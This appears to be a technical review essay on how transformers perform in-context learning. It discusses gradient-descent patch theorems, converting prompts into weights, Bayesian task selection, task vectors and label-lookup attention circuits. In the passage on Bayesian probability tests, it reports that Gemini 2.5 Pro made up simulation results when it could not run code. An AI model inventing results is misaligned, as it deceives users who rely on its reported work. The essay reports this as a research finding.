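We can treat 1/|A(x)|² as the learning rate and write the remaining factor as −Δᵢ. The loss Lᵢ(W) = trace(ΔᵢᵀW) is the sum of the products of matching entries in Δᵢ and W. Its gradient with respect to W is Δᵢ, so one gradient descent step on this loss takes Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁.

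But any sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent in this way. For example, with a learning rate of 1, gradient descent goes from 3 to 7 on the loss −4w, and from 7 to 5 on the loss 2w. This involves no learning, since we chose each loss after looking at the next number. The losses for the patch are constructed in the same way, from the attention output that the next token will produce. They don't measure the error on any demonstration, and in a language model every token, even a comma, would have its own loss.

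So neither the identity nor its gradient form is evidence that a model learns from its prompt. De Wynter (2026) reaches a compatible position by a different argument in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, which argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that characterising it fully takes empirical work. For the patch account, the useful experiments are those that could have come out differently, such as measuring how the patches change with more demonstrations or how many queries one patch can serve.

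### Experiments on regression

Dherin and colleagues first checked their theorem. They trained a 10-layer transformer on linear regression with two features, then compared its outputs when given the context to the outputs of the patched network without the context. Over 100 test tasks, the layers' outputs agreed to about 10⁻⁶. The algebra guarantees agreement up to rounding, so a larger gap would have pointed to a bug.

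Dherin and colleagues compared the patches with fine-tuning to show that they reflect learning of the task and are not just an algebraic coincidence. In a one-layer transformer already trained on regression, they computed the patch for a query after each additional demonstration. They also fine-tuned the same matrix W by gradient descent on the same demonstrations, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. The test loss fell in a similar way under both methods, and the two changes to W pointed in closely similar directions.

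The identity does not require the patch to align with a fine-tuning gradient, so the alignment is evidence about the trained model. I think it is only weak evidence of gradient descent, because any method that gets the answer right should produce some alignment. The transformer had already learned to predict the right target from its prompt, and fine-tuning also moves the prediction towards that target, through the same matrix and with the rest of the network fixed. Repeating the measurement on an untrained transformer, or with scrambled targets, would show how much of the alignment comes from learning the task.

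Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and keeps a running summary. They measured how much each additional demonstration changed the patch. The changes shrank towards zero with attention but stayed erratic with the recurrent network. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this explains why recurrent networks do worse at in-context learning. But softmax attention computes a weighted average, and each new item tends to change an average less as the number of items grows. If the demonstrations have roughly equal shares, the hundredth supplies only about 1% of the total. A softmax layer with random weights could show much the same decline, so the patch can stabilize even if the model hasn't converged on a rule.

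### Patches for current architectures

The original proof relies on bias terms that many current language models lack. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) derive exact patches for models such as Google's Gemma, whose MLP multiplies its input by two matrices and combines the results entry by entry. Each matrix gets a rank-one patch of the same form as before. For the route around the MLP, they use the block's last normalisation step, which rescales the MLP's output and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. Changing those numbers can produce the required shift if no entry of the MLP's output is zero.

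They tested the result on Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, using prompts such as a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They compared the next tokens chosen by the patched model, which received no context, with those chosen by the prompted model. With 32-bit numbers, the tokens always matched. With the less precise but commonly used bfloat16 format, agreement fell to 87.5% because the formula divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version, which puts most of the change into another weight matrix, restored agreement to 100%. Falcon-7B, a model without that final normalisation, matched perfectly in bfloat16 without this change.

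These tests show that the algebra holds in a real language model despite rounding errors. For each token, though, Goldwaser and colleagues ran the original model with the full context, recorded the output of every layer, and computed new patches to reproduce those outputs. They state that the existence of a patch does not imply that the transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

The location of the patch also doesn't show where the model adapts, because infinitely many patches give the same output. In theory, a patch to the final layer alone could absorb the whole context, although this caused numerical problems in practice. Goldwaser and colleagues spread the change over all layers to keep each patch small, so their choice isn't evidence that the model adapts in all of them.

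*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every block and every position in the prompt. Its patch starts from the query alone and reproduces the block's output at any chosen position, including one in the middle of a demonstration. The patch therefore has to make up for both the missing context and the different token at that position. I think this is the clearest sign of how little the identity requires of a model, since a patch that can make the query stand in for another token can make it produce almost any output.

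The experiments used five-layer transformers trained on regression. Different positions had different patches, and the pattern of similarity between positions looked much the same from block to block. At the last position, where the model gives its answer, the patches in different blocks had no consistent relation to one another.

The theorem doesn't cover every possible architecture. If the last normalisation step had no adjustable numbers, the length of its output would be limited, and no change to the weights could absorb a large enough contribution from attention. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real architecture with this property.

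### From a patch per query to reusable weights

With linear attention, a single altered model can meet Shen and colleagues' standard and match the prompted model on every query. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, start from the fact that without a softmax, the demonstrations add

qᵀ (Σⱼ kⱼvⱼᵀ)

to the attention output, where q is the attention query and the sum runs over the demonstrations' tokens. The bracket doesn't contain q. The demonstrations come first in the prompt and can't attend to what follows, so the bracket is the same matrix for every query. One can compute it once, store it, and delete the demonstrations. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the demonstrations (1, 0) with target +1 and (0, 1) with target −1 would leave behind the vector (1, −1). Up to a scale factor, that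 is the rule after one gradient step.

The existing key and value matrices cannot, in general, store the demonstrations' contribution. That contribution must be present even when the input is all zeros, but such an input gives zero keys and values whatever the matrices are. Chen and colleagues therefore add a bias term to each attention layer, increasing the parameter count by about 1%. They tested this on a 12-layer linear transformer whose task was to repeat letter pairings from earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was 99.95% with the prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% again once the prompt had been converted into bias terms.

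Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to Chen and colleagues' work, because the theorem needs no new kind of parameter in a block that already has biases. But the two results answer different questions, since Chen and colleagues want one set of parameters for all inputs, whereas the MLP patch can change with every query.

With softmax attention, a prompt can't be converted exactly into weights, because the exponentials don't separate into a part for the query and a fixed part for the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues approximated the softmax in GPT-2 and stored the resulting bias terms. Removing the prompt had changed the logits by 16.56%, and after conversion the difference was still 9.17%. The stored prompt did affect the generated text. With a sentence about Bill Gates stored this way, the model continued "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, whereas the unconverted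 model named a cryptocurrency exchange.

Dherin and colleagues also fit one static patch to many queries by least squares. For the three queries of the worked example, the best patch is a matrix with 2/3 in every entry. It turns the first two attention outputs into (2/3, 2/3) and the third into (4/3, 4/3), when all three should be (1, 1). In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, they fitted static patches to between 1 and 100 queries and tested each patch on 100 new ones. Patches fitted to few queries overfitted, but with 100 queries the patch was nearly as accurate on the new ones as the full context. However, each query had only two features, so 100 of them covered the likely inputs densely, whereas a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions.

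Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried the method on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They ran the model on a few examples with and without an instruction. They averaged the differences in attention output to get a bias patch and fitted a matrix patch by least squares, layer by layer.

| Task | Prompted model | Patched model without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
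| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

For most of these tasks, the prompt was an instruction such as "Sum the numbers:" with no demonstrations. The examples used to fit the patch included the answers, so the procedure is closer to training on five or ten solved examples, with the prompted model's internal states as targets, than to extracting a rule from a prompt.

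The dictionary task is the closest one here to a prompt with invented labels, because the model can't know the entries in advance. The patch was also most brittle on this task. When Mazzawi and colleagues reworded the lookup question, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries but stayed at 100% with only one or two. The patches for larger dictionaries had stored the pairings together with the form of the question, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

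Other methods of replacing a prompt have also failed in some settings. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) replaces an instruction to name capital cities with a single hand-made vector, inserted at an early layer. Accuracy on the countries used to develop the vector was 85.1% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and about 5.9% in the chat-tuned version. For spatial reasoning, *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports that edits computed by formula failed, while gradient training on worked solutions reached high accuracy.

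Patches trained to serve many queries also differ from the theorem's rank-one patches. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) trains changes to the attention weights to replace demonstrations. It measures the size and stable rank of the changes in each layer. Stable rank is near one if a single direction accounts for most of the change. The changes were spread over different layers and directions, and the layers with the largest changes did not always have the highest stable rank. The rank of one in the theorem comes from solving for a single vector at a time, so it does not indicate how complicated a reusable rule would be.

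Even a reusable patch that works may not contain a rule for the task. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) examines 138 attempts to write the effect of demonstrations directly into a model's weights. In 108 of them, the editor first estimated how the demonstrations changed the model's internal state, much as Mazzawi and colleagues did. But in one attempt on a past-tense task, the editor, the language model Fable 5.1, found a wording of the question that the unedited model already answered correctly, then altered the weights so that the test format had the same effect as that wording. The same happened with English-to-French translation in a 7-billion-parameter model. The edits improved the answers, but the unedited models could already form a past tense or translate a word.

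## The view that examples select a task the model already knows

If an unedited model can already form a past tense, the prompt only has to indicate that this is the task. Xie and colleagues propose that demonstrations do this. On their account, a model learns many tasks during pretraining, which they call latent concepts because no training document names the concept behind it. Biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word of a document, the model has to infer what kind of document it is, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

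### Averaging over known tasks

The model's prediction is an average over tasks, which Xie and colleagues write as an integral. For a finite stock of tasks it is the sum

p(label | prompt) = Σ p(label | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the weights:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(task) · p(prompt | task)

Here p(task) is the task's prior probability, and p(prompt | task) is how probable the prompt is under that task. With no demonstrations, the average is the prior.

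Suppose a model knows two tasks for film reviews, ordinary sentiment labelling and a flipped version in which good reviews are labelled "negative". The starting odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary task. Under each task, a clear review gets that task's correct label with probability 0.8 and the other label with probability 0.2. A demonstration with a flipped label is four times as probable under the flipped task, so each one divides the odds by 4. The last column gives the margin of "positive" over "negative" for a clearly good review.

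| Flipped demonstrations | Odds, ordinary to flipped | Weight of the flipped task | Margin for a good review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1% | 1.35 |
| 1 | 24.75 | 4% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 6.19 | 14% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 39% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 72% | −0.54 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 91% | −1.08 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 98% | −1.30 |

The decision changes at the fourth demonstration. The two tasks have the same boundary with the labels swapped, so all the other reviews change label at the same time. The model only multiplied probabilities and did not measure an error and reduce it, so a decision rule can change abruptly without an optimiser.

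It doesn't rule one out either. Gradient descent on a linear rule could change a classifier weight from positive to negative, which would also leave the boundary in place and swap its sides. The two processes differ later. An average can never be more confident than the most confident task in it, so the margin here can't fall below −1.39, whereas gradient descent on a logistic loss keeps enlarging the classifier weights for as long as the rule separates the demonstrations.

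A model can select even a rare task from few demonstrations, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against it. If those odds start at a million to one, the task becomes more likely than not at the tenth flipped demonstration.

### When the right task wins

A few-shot prompt differs from ordinary text because it joins unrelated demonstrations. In a biography, for example, another person's name rarely follows a nationality, and under the formula such a join counts as misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the weights of all other tasks still shrink exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, if each demonstration carries more information about the right task than the joins take away. In the limit, the model makes the best possible predictions. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that this distribution includes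 the right task, and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and produces a token from each.

The information comes from the items as well as the labels, so longer demonstrations should help. Xie and colleagues confirmed this with small transformers and recurrent networks trained on 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. When they trained a transformer on a single concept, or on random transitions, extra demonstrations didn't help. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from the training documents. The task-selection view predicts this failure, because it holds that examples select among tasks the model has already learned.

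*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives a guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations instead of the infinite limit. It allows imperfect pretraining and almost any mixture of tasks, provided that no task is too rare, every token always has a nonzero probability, text on either side of a line break is roughly independent, and the tasks are distinguishable. The number of demonstrations required then grows only polynomially as the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure shrink. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a related bound of log(N)/τ on the error, for a mixture of N components and a context of length τ.

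Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in their setting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". This follows largely from the setting, in which every task is already part of the pretraining mixture. Their theorem shows that selecting among these tasks would be efficient, but whether language models work this way is an empirical question.

### Random labels

If the labels in a prompt are random, about half agree with ordinary sentiment and half contradict it. In the example, each label that agrees multiplies the odds by 4 and each that contradicts it divides them by 4, so eight of each leave the odds at 99 to 1. The model should therefore keep labelling reviews in the ordinary way.

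Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that giving the demonstrations random labels instead of correct ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They scored each model in two ways, by the probability of the label given the item (direct) and by the probability of the item given the label (channel).

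Other changes hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the items with sentences from an unrelated corpus, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, but by at most 2 with channel scoring. Prompts that listed only items or only labels generally did no better than prompts with no demonstrations. So the models did use the demonstrations, but mainly for information about the kind of text, the labels and the format, which all help identify the task.

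With direct scoring, three of the models in these averages were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. The averages also hide a large drop for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which lost nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial phrases when the labels were random.

Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than without demonstrations. In the worked example, 16 flipped labels would have reversed every answer. The model would have kept to the ordinary task only if that task's starting odds exceeded four billion to one, or if each demonstration counted for much less than 4 to 1. Part of the difference between GPT-J's result and the worked example may come from datasets with more than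 two classes, where wrong labels don't necessarily reverse the task consistently.

A score based on decisions also misses changes in the margin that don't alter its sign. In the table, three flipped demonstrations cut the margin from 1.35 to 0.26 without changing any predicted label. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) found that the labels in demonstrations affect the predicted probabilities. They also found that models can learn new tasks from demonstrations, although preferences from pretraining persist.

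The task-selection view can explain a persistent preference for the ordinary task if that task starts out much more probable than the alternatives. But a Bayesian model's initial preferences should fade as consistent evidence accumulates, so a preference that survived very many demonstrations would be evidence against exact Bayesian averaging. Kossen and colleagues' results on new tasks challenge the view more directly. They contradict the strict form of Min and colleagues' suggestion that in-context learning may not work when pretraining has not already captured the relation between items and labels.

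### Task vectors

If demonstrations select a task, the model's internal state should encode which one. Researchers test this by patching, which means copying part of the internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied a single vector from a run with demonstrations into a run without them, and the model then performed the demonstrated task on a new query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) got a similar effect with "function vectors", which they built from the outputs of a few attention heads.

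Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested how much of the internal state such a patch must include. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts built from CounterFact, a dataset of factual relations, and corrupted the demonstrations so that they no longer shared one relation. They then patched in part of the residual stream from the intact prompt. A subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while the remaining dimensions together restored none. Patching in the subspace from a prompt about a different relation redirected the answers toward that relation. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

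Patching shows that information in these dimensions is enough to change the answer, but Tang and colleagues warn that a patch can do this through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The tasks also involved the kind of facts that the model could have learned in pretraining. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a model switches between relations it already knows, but weaker evidence about how it handles prompts with a new classification rule.

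A compact vector doesn't prove that the model selected a task it already knew. A linear classifier over 70 features is itself a vector of 70 numbers. If the model had fitted those numbers to the demonstrations, copying them into another run would transfer the rule in the same way.

### From recalling tasks to a general rule

Knowing exactly which tasks a model has seen makes it easier to tell whether a vector identifies a stored task or contains a fitted rule. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K ten-state Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

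The transformer could predict the next state in two ways. It could identify which of the K chains had produced the sequence and use that chain's transition probabilities, stored in its parameters. This works after a short sequence but only for chains from training. Or it could base its prediction on which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain but needs a longer sequence.

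With few chains, the transformer learned to recall them. With more than about 94, it learned the general rule, and the change was so sharp that near the threshold some training runs acquired the rule and others never did. Below about 7,000 chains, long training replaced the general rule with recall. Gibson and colleagues expect the rule to last above that number, but 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

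They explain the lower threshold as a race between two circuits, one that generalises and one that memorises. Slowing the learning of the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the model the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold appears to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

The recalling transformers contained a task vector, an average over all neighbouring pairs of states in the sequence. Patching in the vector from a chain B sequence made the model predict with chain B's probabilities while it processed a chain A sequence. Gibson and colleagues could decode the probability of each stored chain from this vector more easily than the transition statistics, as expected if the model were selecting a chain. But when they trained a simplified version of the circuit on enough chains, with a large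 enough vector, it also predicted chains it had never seen. The same kind of circuit can therefore select a stored task or apply a general rule, depending on what it was trained on.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) had found a similar transition in transformers trained on regression. Gibson and colleagues cite that work and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), by Wurgaft and colleagues, among the studies that link in-context learning to the diversity of the training data. The result may also help explain Xie and colleagues' failure on unseen concepts, since a model trained on only five concepts can do well in training without learning anything general.

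Even a general rule can be Bayesian. Tang and colleagues restate a standard result for the case where the stock of tasks contains every linear rule, with starting probabilities that follow a bell curve around zero. The average over all these rules is then ridge regression, the same method that trained toy transformers match. With one feature, it estimates the classifier weight as

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²)

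where σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets. If σ² = 1 and every demonstration has x = 1 and y = 2, the estimate is 1 after one demonstration, 1.33 after two and 1.5 after three, and it approaches 2. There is no abrupt switch here, although the formula is the same one that produced the switch between the two sentiment tasks.

So whether the Bayesian formula describes selecting or fitting depends on the tasks it averages over. We could call ridge regression "selection" from infinitely many rules, but then the selection account would no longer predict failure on new linear rules. It predicts that failure only if the set of tasks is limited, and nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text.

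One way to avoid this problem is to give a pretrained model a structure it can't have stored. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used sequences of ordinary nouns produced by random walks on an arbitrary network of 16 words, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found both shapes in Llama-3.1-8B's internal state, along separate directions. When they patched the last position's state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model favoured grid neighbours, even for pairs of words that were absent from the ring prompt. They conclude that the model infers the overall structure and copies local transitions at the same time.

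The patching is weaker evidence than it may seem. In late layers, the state at the last position already contains much of the next-word prediction, so the patch may transfer an answer instead of a grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also added a single direction, the average difference between grid and ring prompts, which is less likely to contain any particular answer. Adding this direction moved the predictions about 45% of the way from ring to grid, but predictions of specific unseen pairs were much harder to change.

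### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

A model that averages over tasks exactly as the formula prescribes must meet certain conditions, which researchers can test without knowing its tasks. One is the martingale property, which requires the model's current probability for an outcome to equal the average probability it would give after the next observation, weighted by its own predictions for that observation.

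Suppose a model gives 75% weight to a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and 25% to one that lands heads 20% of the time. It predicts heads with probability 0.65. Heads would raise this to about 0.754, and tails would lower it to about 0.457. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, so the expected new prediction is still 0.65. If the expected prediction were 0.7, the model should already have predicted 0.7.

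Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models on synthetic tasks of this kind, using coin tosses and normally distributed numbers. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

Changing the order of the demonstrations provides another test. If demonstrations are independent given the task, their probabilities multiply, so their order should make no difference, but language models are sensitive to it. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction but argue that the size of the error matters more. They measure the error as extra log loss, which is how many more bits a code based on the model's predictions would need than one based on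 the Bayesian predictions. They prove that the average extra log loss from using a single order equals the extra log loss of the prediction averaged over orders, plus a penalty for not averaging.

The measured effects were small. After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, with a 1% share of uniform guessing mixed in, had an excess log loss of 0.020 bits per toss, compared with 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, averaging the 7B model's predictions over 16 orders of eight demonstrations lowered the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212, with no clear change in accuracy.

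However, predicting coin tosses mostly requires counting. After four tosses, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over toss orders, were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequency of heads. But adding one to the counts of heads and tails before computing the frequency matched the model nearly as well. That method is also Bayesian, and it starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The coin results therefore support the claim that the model's predictions are nearly Bayesian, but not the claim that it selects from a limited set of tasks.

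Kim and colleagues extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in one continuous text, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities for the options should have stayed constant, but they drifted over about the first five answers before settling. Kim and colleagues describe the settled state as coherent, but note that stable averages are necessary, not sufficient, for the martingale property. Coherence also didn't improve accuracy. On one commonsense benchmark, the estimate from these long sequences was right 50% of the time, against 78% when the model answered once. Starting the sequence with five independently drawn answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

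In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with exact answers. They invented classes of proteins, gave each model every relevant probability and some experimental results, and asked how probable each class was. Without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), all five models they tested departed substantially from Bayes' rule. With reasoning, the three that supported it came close to the exact answers on the simpler problems. On harder problems that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code. Given Python, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the correct probabilities.

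Reasoning and code let a model apply Bayes' rule explicitly over many forward passes, so these successes are little evidence of what one forward pass does with demonstrations. The results without reasoning are more relevant. Filbry and colleagues observed that the newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

A model can make that kind of error and still select tasks. If the model in the sentiment example counted each flipped demonstration as 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, it would violate Bayes' rule but still switch to the flipped task, at the seventh demonstration instead of the fourth. If it gave recent demonstrations extra weight, it would be sensitive to order but still select from the same tasks. Filbry and colleagues cite Kossen and colleagues for evidence that models weight demonstrations by position. Failing these tests therefore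 refutes only the ideal form of task selection, in which the model weights each demonstration exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

Sensitivity to order can be consistent with Bayes' rule, because order matters in ordinary text and, in Xie and colleagues' theory, the demonstrations are not independent under the training distribution. The accuracy of their small transformer varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between different orders of the same four demonstrations. New tasks challenge the account more than imperfect weights do, because a model that can only select among tasks it already knows should fail on new ones, however accurately it updates.

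## The view that the model looks up labels by similarity

A model that copies labels from its prompt does not need to have been trained on the task. The simplest known mechanism of this kind is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines by its behaviour on random sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then at the next A the head attends to B and makes it more probable as the next token. In small models this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of B also holds a record of A. The second finds positions whose record matches the current token and copies the tokens at those positions to the output.

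The rule works for pairs the model has never seen, but it can mislead. As induction heads formed during training, one model got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" in a passage where "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice.

Classification needs a looser match, because the query is rarely identical to a demonstration. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that can match in this looser way. They gave the model lines such as "July bird: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the digit marks one of four classes, defined by whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right class, compared with about 25% for an even spread over the four classes. The same head also copied random sequences. Removing induction heads from small models sharply reduced in-context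 learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

A repeated pairing can also override the content of an item. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found that repeating "Answer is A" raised LLaMA-7B's probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. In one of their sentiment prompts, LLaMA-65B labelled a report of falling revenue as positive, probably because "True" repeatedly followed "Answer:" in the demonstrations.

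### Label tokens as storage

A useful lookup needs a position that holds information about both an item and its label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found that label tokens hold both in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. When they stopped the label tokens from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, the models' answers changed considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to random other tokens, had little effect. In the deeper layers, the final position's attention to each label token predicted the answer well.

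In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) used the labels "foo" and "bar" and found that intervening in 1% of the attention heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. They proposed that in these heads, the query and key matrices measure the similarity between the final position and each label position, and the value matrices extract the label.

### One prompt through the circuit

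Gao and Gao worked out how these parts fit together in three base models, meaning models trained on text but not tuned for conversation. The models are Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the restaurant prompt, where the query is "I would not go back to that place", the steps in Qwen3-4B are as follows:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label token back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the residual stream there. The "bar" after the cold soup now carries the information "complaint" as well as its own identity.
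2. At the arrow after the query, other heads compute the class of the query sentence. Two of them account for 40% of the effect of changing the query's class.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the classes stored at the label tokens. They attend more to labels that followed complaints and copy out those labels, in this case "bar".
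4. About two dozen heads, called brakes, push down whichever label came last. The readers favour recent labels, and the brakes offset this.

If the model looks up labels by similarity, the stored class should act through the attention keys and the label through the values. Gao and Gao tested this by patching keys and values separately from altered prompts into the original one. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt lowered the margin of the original answer by 7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B. For the eight most selective readers, patching in the new values lowered it by 2.16 nats, while patching in the new keys raised it by 0.56 nats.

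They then kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, so that "foo", for example, followed a complaint. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats in a set of six-demonstration prompts. This time the keys of the same eight readers lowered it by 0.55 nats, and their values raised it by 0.10. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08 nats, within the measurement error.

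That control also shows that this lookup is coarser than an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. If the query concerned a restaurant, a nearest-neighbour classifier would give more weight to a complaint about a restaurant than to one about a film. Here, only the class of a demonstration's sentence measurably affected the answer.

Gao and Gao also disabled groups of heads by replacing each head's output with its average, using prompts they had not used to choose the heads. The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones.

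| Heads disabled | Change in margin, Qwen3-4B | Change in margin, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. The middle-layer heads that write the class are also hard to isolate, and disabling six of them had no more effect than disabling six random heads.

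To measure how much of the answer passes through the readers, Gao and Gao again changed the class of one demonstration's sentence. They then patched only the outputs of twenty readers from the altered prompt into the original. This reproduced about 60% of the change in the margin in Qwen3-4B, 45% to 54% in Llama-3.2-3B (depending on the labels), and all of it in SmolLM3-3B.

The remaining 40% in Qwen3-4B may come from the same mechanism, since these were only twenty of about ninety readers. In another test, Gao and Gao kept 79 heads intact and replaced the outputs of all the others at the final arrow. The model retained about 60% of its margin, but almost none when they kept a random set of similar size instead. This test covers only the reading of the label tokens, because every earlier position ran normally.

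Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule or following a gradient. The readers' attention depends on the class of the query, unlike in Zhang and Cao's toy transformer. However, a first gradient step from zero is also a similarity vote, so the finding is mainly evidence against later steps that correct errors.

### When the lookup opens

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied labels would often be wrong. But a head's softmax attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing to retrieve. The reader heads put this spare attention on the first position in the prompt.

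Suppose that, before the softmax divides by the total, each matching label token has a weight of 3, each non-matching one has a weight of 1, and all other tokens, including the first, have a combined weight of 6. With six label tokens of each kind, the matching ones get 18/(18 + 6 + 6) = 60% of the attention. If a signal increases the first token's weight so that the combined weight of the other tokens rises from 6 to 96, the matching labels' share falls to 18/(18 + 6 + 96) = 15%. A signal can therefore suppress the lookup without changing how well any class matches.

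In Qwen3-4B, the signal that turns on label retrieval depends on whether any label has occurred twice, which sixteen early heads help detect. When Gao and Gao added this signal to prompts without repeated labels, the first position's score relative to the matching labels fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three reader heads, reducing its relative weight by a factor of 6 to 38. Without intervention, the model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

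The gate varies more across models than the readers do. When no label repeats, Llama-3.2-3B still outputs one of the labels on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Disabling the heads that detect repeats moved the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but changed answers as predicted only in Qwen3-4B.

Results from a toy model suggest that a gate forms when copying would otherwise be penalised. Gao and Gao trained a transformer of 3.4 million parameters from scratch on synthetic classification prompts. It learned to store classes at label tokens and look them up, but on most training mixes it had no gate. A gate appeared only when the training data included prompts that had no repeated labels and whose answers the model could not predict from the demonstrations. Four of five runs with this mix learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

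The account predicted attention less accurately on longer prompts. Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula like the one above to each head, using twelve-demonstration prompts with two to six classes. The formula predicted the heads' attention fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class. On prompts with eighteen demonstrations, the median error was 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B, about twice the limit they had set, and the formula overestimated the attention of more than 90% of the heads. One head put 18% of its attention on the matching labels when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Extra demonstrations seem to divide a fixed share of attention, and Gao and Gao cannot yet explain why.

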